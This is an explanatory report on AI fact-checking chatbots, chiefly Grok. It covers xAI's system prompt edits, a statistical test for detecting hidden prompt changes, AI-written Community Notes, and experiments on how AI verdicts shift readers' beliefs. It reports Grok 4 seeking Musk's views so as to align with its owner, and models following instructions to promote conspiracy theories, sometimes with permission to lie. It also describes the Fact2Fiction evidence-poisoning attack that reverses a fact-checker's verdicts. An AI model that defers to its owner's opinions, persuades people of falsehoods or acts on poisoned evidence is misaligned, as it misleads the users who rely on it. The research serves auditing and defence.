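| 9 | Removed the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | Added a similar line, saying that a response "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 15 | Removed a line that encouraged dry humour and allowed vulgarity |
| 15 | Added a line telling Grok not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

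The New York Times used 41 political questions to measure the effect of that summer's edits. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

Most of these questions concern opinions, but Grok's answers to factual questions changed too. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that after xAI added the line about political incorrectness, Grok responded to the Times that data since 2016 linked the left with more violent incidents. A broad instruction can thus change answers on topics it doesn't mention, sometimes in a direction its writer didn't want. The February instruction was narrower, and its purpose was easier to see.

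### One edit for every user

An attacker who plants a false web page affects only the people whose questions lead the chatbot to that page. The system prompt is part of every conversation, and models generally give it priority over the user's requests, so editing it immediately affects everyone who uses that chatbot.

Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests were a 10% sample from 59 days, which implies about 8,100 requests a day, counting only those that used one of four common English phrases such as "is this true". An edit that lasted three hours would apply to about 1,000 of these requests. The May edit disrupted conversations on any topic, but a line about one person would alter only answers about that person.

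xAI could also undo the February line almost immediately, whereas a falsehood in a model's weights may survive further training. But the answers Grok had already posted would remain on X unless someone deleted them, and most people who read them would have no reason to ask again.

### What published instructions reveal

Neumann and colleagues note that most companies keep their system prompts confidential. xAI is more open, which let users see the prompt and catch the February edit, and let researchers date several of the July edits to the day. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes the company's promise in May that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

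The published prompt history was incomplete within two months. xAI blamed the July posts on instructions that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text does not appear in the earlier published versions. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompt the bot was using. Willison recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even then, readers would have to trust that xAI had published everything the model received.

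Even a complete prompt would not show what the model learned in training. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model inferred that it should align with the company or its owner. If so, the prompt contained no instruction to do this, and a reader could not have predicted the behaviour from it. xAI addressed the problem with the line it added to the prompt on 15 July.

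Grok's answers can also change when xAI replaces the model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using conversations about abortion in which users revealed their politics. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and its answers differed substantially from Grok 3's.

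The audit also found that Grok's later answers about gun control mirrored the identity a user had revealed while discussing abortion. None of the other systems tested did this. The audit concludes that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change between releases or it was a side effect of training. Gun control and abortion are policy questions, so the results don't show that Grok's factual verdicts depend on who is asking, but they do suggest that auditors should pose questions as several kinds of user.

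### Testing the answers for a change

An outsider can look for hidden edits by asking the same questions repeatedly. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical test for this purpose. The auditor collects several answers to each question on two occasions. Software turns every answer into a vector representing its meaning, averages the vectors from each occasion, and calculates how similar the two averages are.

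Chatbots vary their wording, so the averages will differ slightly even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, the software pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and calculates the similarity again. After many such shuffles,

p = (shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower) / (all shuffles)

If p is below 0.05, the difference between the two occasions is larger than chance would usually produce, and it counts as a change. The test was correct in all 50 trials that started from Grok 4's real system prompt, 37 with altered instructions and 13 with unaltered ones. In trials with short invented prompts and other models, it was correct 95% to 100% of the time.

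The test can show that answers have changed, but not whether they have become less accurate. A new model or an honest correction would also trigger it. An auditor who ran it weekly on one subject could expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. The test also needs answers from before the edit, on a subject the edit affects, so questions about religion would probably not have exposed the February line about Musk and Trump.

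### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has also let AI writers propose Community Notes, while people decide which notes are helpful. AI-written notes rose from an average of 11% of all notes rated helpful in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*.

Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact-Checking on Social Media* describes the first field test of an LLM system that writes fact-checking notes. The test ran on X for three months. The system searches the web and X, handles text, images and video, and drafts a note. X's contributors then rate the note, which makes the test more realistic than a benchmark.

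This design limits what a single edit can do. Altering one writer's instructions could make it propose slanted notes, but readers would see them only if contributors with different rating habits found them helpful. X still controls the software that counts the ratings, and the ban on displaying confirmations shows how much one setting matters. But X publishes that software along with the notes and ratings, so Wack and Warren were able to find the setting and count the notes it had blocked. Outsiders have no comparable record for working out why Grok gave a particular verdict.

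Community Notes appear slowly and on few posts. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about in early 2026 had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. AI writers could increase the number of notes, but each note still needs human raters, who may be getting harder to find.

Indicator cites a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that compares Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok arrived on X with a projection from earlier trends. Requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. The comparison assumes that the earlier trends would have continued without Grok, so something else may have caused part of the decline. But if people are asking Grok instead of writing and rating notes, Grok is weakening Community Notes, which is slower but doesn't depend on xAI's instructions.

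## What an AI fact check does to readers' beliefs

A chatbot's wrong verdict does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. In experiments, readers shift their beliefs toward wrong verdicts, sometimes about as much as toward correct ones. Accurate answers can also lower belief in false claims, even within days of a news event.

### The headline experiment

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 people in the US saw 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and half of each set favoured Democrats. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it on social media.

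Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, while others saw ChatGPT's assessment below each headline or a button that revealed it. In 2024 the researchers added people who read human-written fact checks.

The assessments came from a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

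The main measure was discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

A reader who believes every headline or none has a discernment score of zero. A fact check that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally leaves the score unchanged. Discernment in sharing is calculated with the same formula, using the headlines people were willing to share instead of the ones they believed.

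| Fact check | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 points | 8.5 points |
| ChatGPT, always shown | 34.8 points | 8.1 points |
| ChatGPT, on request | 39.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Written by humans | 57.4 points | 17.5 points |

With 20 true and 20 false headlines, a score of 39.3 means that people believed about 7.9 more true headlines than false ones on average. The difference was 7.0 for people who always saw ChatGPT's assessment and 11.5 for those who read human fact checks. The drop with ChatGPT could be due to chance, but the gain with human fact checks was too large for chance to explain.

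### Right, wrong and unsure answers

The next table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's assessment with people who saw none. The changes are in percentage points, adjusted for age and education.

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
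| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |

Four of these changes were statistically significant in both analyses. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labeled them false, and were more willing to share true headlines when it labeled them true. They were also more likely to believe and share false headlines when its answer was uncertain, though this result comes from only two headlines.

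On average across all headlines, belief in true ones fell by 0.9 points and belief in false ones rose by 3.6, which accounts for the 4.5-point drop in discernment. When the AI correctly called a headline false, its verdict did not make people believe the headline less.

Human fact checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either. Most of their benefit came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. ChatGPT confirmed too few true headlines to have much of this effect. Readers probably doubted many true headlines to begin with, since most headlines here were shown with a picture and an opening sentence. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people are more sceptical of headlines shown this way.

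The experiment doesn't show that people trust humans more than machines, because the human fact checks differed from the AI ones in other ways too. They were always right, began with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, and the researchers tested them a year later than the rest.

People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment opened it for slightly more than half of the headlines. The share of false headlines they believed was 29 points higher when they had opened a correct assessment than when they had not. People may have opened the assessment mainly for headlines they already believed, so this gap doesn't measure its effect.

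### Explanations compared with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared giving readers an AI's verdict and explanation with giving them evidence to judge for themselves. Each of the 80 participants received 20 claims from a collection whose writers had tried to make the claims hard to check. ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether it was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

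People judged 74% of claims correctly with the explanations and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But accuracy with the two kinds of help differed greatly when the claims were divided by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
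|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Adding the passages did not significantly help, although people took the time to read them.

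Si and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by having ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. This raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had originally got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the rest. ChatGPT could also invent evidence for the wrong side. For example, Joe Torre ranks fifth in baseball history for wins as a manager, but ChatGPT said he ranked third when arguing for a false claim about him.

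These figures give a rough idea of when each kind of help is best. If a model is right on a share a of claims, readers' expected accuracy is

- with explanations: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)
- with passages: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)
- with arguments for both sides: 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a)

Explanations help readers more than passages do if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and more than two-sided arguments do if it is right more than 60% of the time. These thresholds assume that readers rely on a model to the same extent however accurate it is, and each kind of help was tested on only 16 readers. But a model's average accuracy doesn't protect readers when an attacker has targeted a particular claim. If the attack succeeds, the last column of the table applies.

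### Newer models with web search

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test using GPT-5.1 with live web search. The researchers set up one chatbot to use left-leaning sources and express left-leaning views, and another to do the same for the right. Both bots also consulted fact-checking sites where possible. Their verdicts were correct 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the type of headline.

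The 705 participants rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about the headlines, and then rated their trust again. In the first study they used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Verdict | Used both bots | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
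| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the AI correctly called it true. Calling a false headline true raised trust less than calling it false lowered it, so an attacker may find it easier to discredit a true story than to promote a false one.

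The results are better than ChatGPT's in 2023, probably in large part because the new bots confirmed most true headlines. A verdict of "unverifiable" also lowered trust in false headlines, whereas uncertain verdicts from ChatGPT had raised belief in them. But the new experiment had no control group that rated the headlines twice without seeing a fact check, so some of the change may come from people feeling expected to revise their ratings.

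### Political trust in the chatbot

A bot's politics made little difference in that experiment. People generally recognised which way it leaned but followed its verdicts anyway. The main exception was true headlines far from a person's own politics, where trust rose less if the bot also seemed politically distant.

Naming a well-known chatbot may matter more. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the US, Renault and colleagues found that fact checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, a split that naming Perplexity did not cause.

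Accusations of bias can also weaken a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against them made it less persuasive. Someone who wants people to keep believing a false claim could therefore attack the fact-checker's reputation without changing its answers.

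AI fact checks may still influence partisan readers. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes a simulated social media feed in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. It concludes that AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce these readers' engagement with such posts.

### Conversations that lower false beliefs

A chatbot can also address a person's own reasons for believing something. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both began within a week of the event, when little was known. The 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second already suspected a conspiracy.

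Some participants discussed their theory with a model instructed to reduce their belief in it. Others read a list of known facts or talked to the model about something unrelated. In both experiments, belief on a 0 to 100 scale was about 7 points lower after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one. The debunking conversation did more than supply facts, since belief after it was also 5.6 and 6.5 points lower than after reading the list.

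After the attack on Trump, the model had few facts to use. It relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. A chatbot can therefore be useful when reliable information is scarce, even without giving a definite verdict.

The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, someone tried to kill Trump again. People from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this attempt would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking group was no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about an attack on a church in Michigan, though its general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

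*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that personalised replies made people's beliefs more accurate, compared with a control group.

### Models told to promote a false claim

The same persuasive ability can be used to promote falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 people in the US to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Each person then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In most of the tests, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

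The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

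GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively with OpenAI's safeguards as without them. But when GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, though three of the four newer models did not resist them.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an attack through the operator's instructions, and people had trouble noticing it. They rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and no more biased. When its safeguards were removed, promoting a theory also increased people's trust in AI more than debunking one did.

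Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments when promoting a theory cut the effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model argued against the theory in some conversations. The remaining effect came largely from accurate facts presented misleadingly, which is also how truthful posts led models to accept rumours.

Promotion had less effect on what people said they would post. After debunking, the share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion by Claude, Gemini or Grok, it rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they have only just started to believe.

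Corrections worked well. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. But these people were corrected immediately, while users of a manipulated chatbot might never learn that it had misled them.

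### Repeated use

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone.

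People were about 21 percentage points more accurate while using the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they did worse on fake items.

This might mean that people had come to depend on the chatbot, but no comparison group judged news for a month without AI, so boredom or tiredness could also explain it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

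Before the experiment, Rani and colleagues had also removed the news items their system misjudged, so participants had little reason to become wary of it. If people check less after weeks of good answers, an attack on a usually reliable fact-checker could mislead more of them than these short experiments suggest.

### Estimating the effect of an attack

None of these experiments showed readers the output of a fact-checker after an outsider had tampered with its evidence or reworded the claim. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a correct explanation raised readers' accuracy by 26 points over seeing the claim alone, and an incorrect one lowered it by 14. These results suggest that an attack that turned a correct explanation into an incorrect one would lower readers' accuracy on that claim by roughly 40 points.

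The Fact2Fiction attack reversed 42.4% of the correct verdicts of the fact-checking system DEFAME by planting passages equal to 1% of the stored evidence. If readers relied on DEFAME as they did on ChatGPT, their accuracy on the targeted claims would fall by about 17 percentage points (0.424 × 40).

The real figure could be higher. When readers correctly rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. Fact2Fiction keeps its false answers consistent, so readers would lose that clue. The figure could also be lower, because readers outside an experiment may ignore the verdict, check other sources or already know the answer.

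Researchers usually show people equal numbers of true and false headlines. In ordinary news, true stories are much more common than false ones, so the results understate the harm from rejecting true stories.
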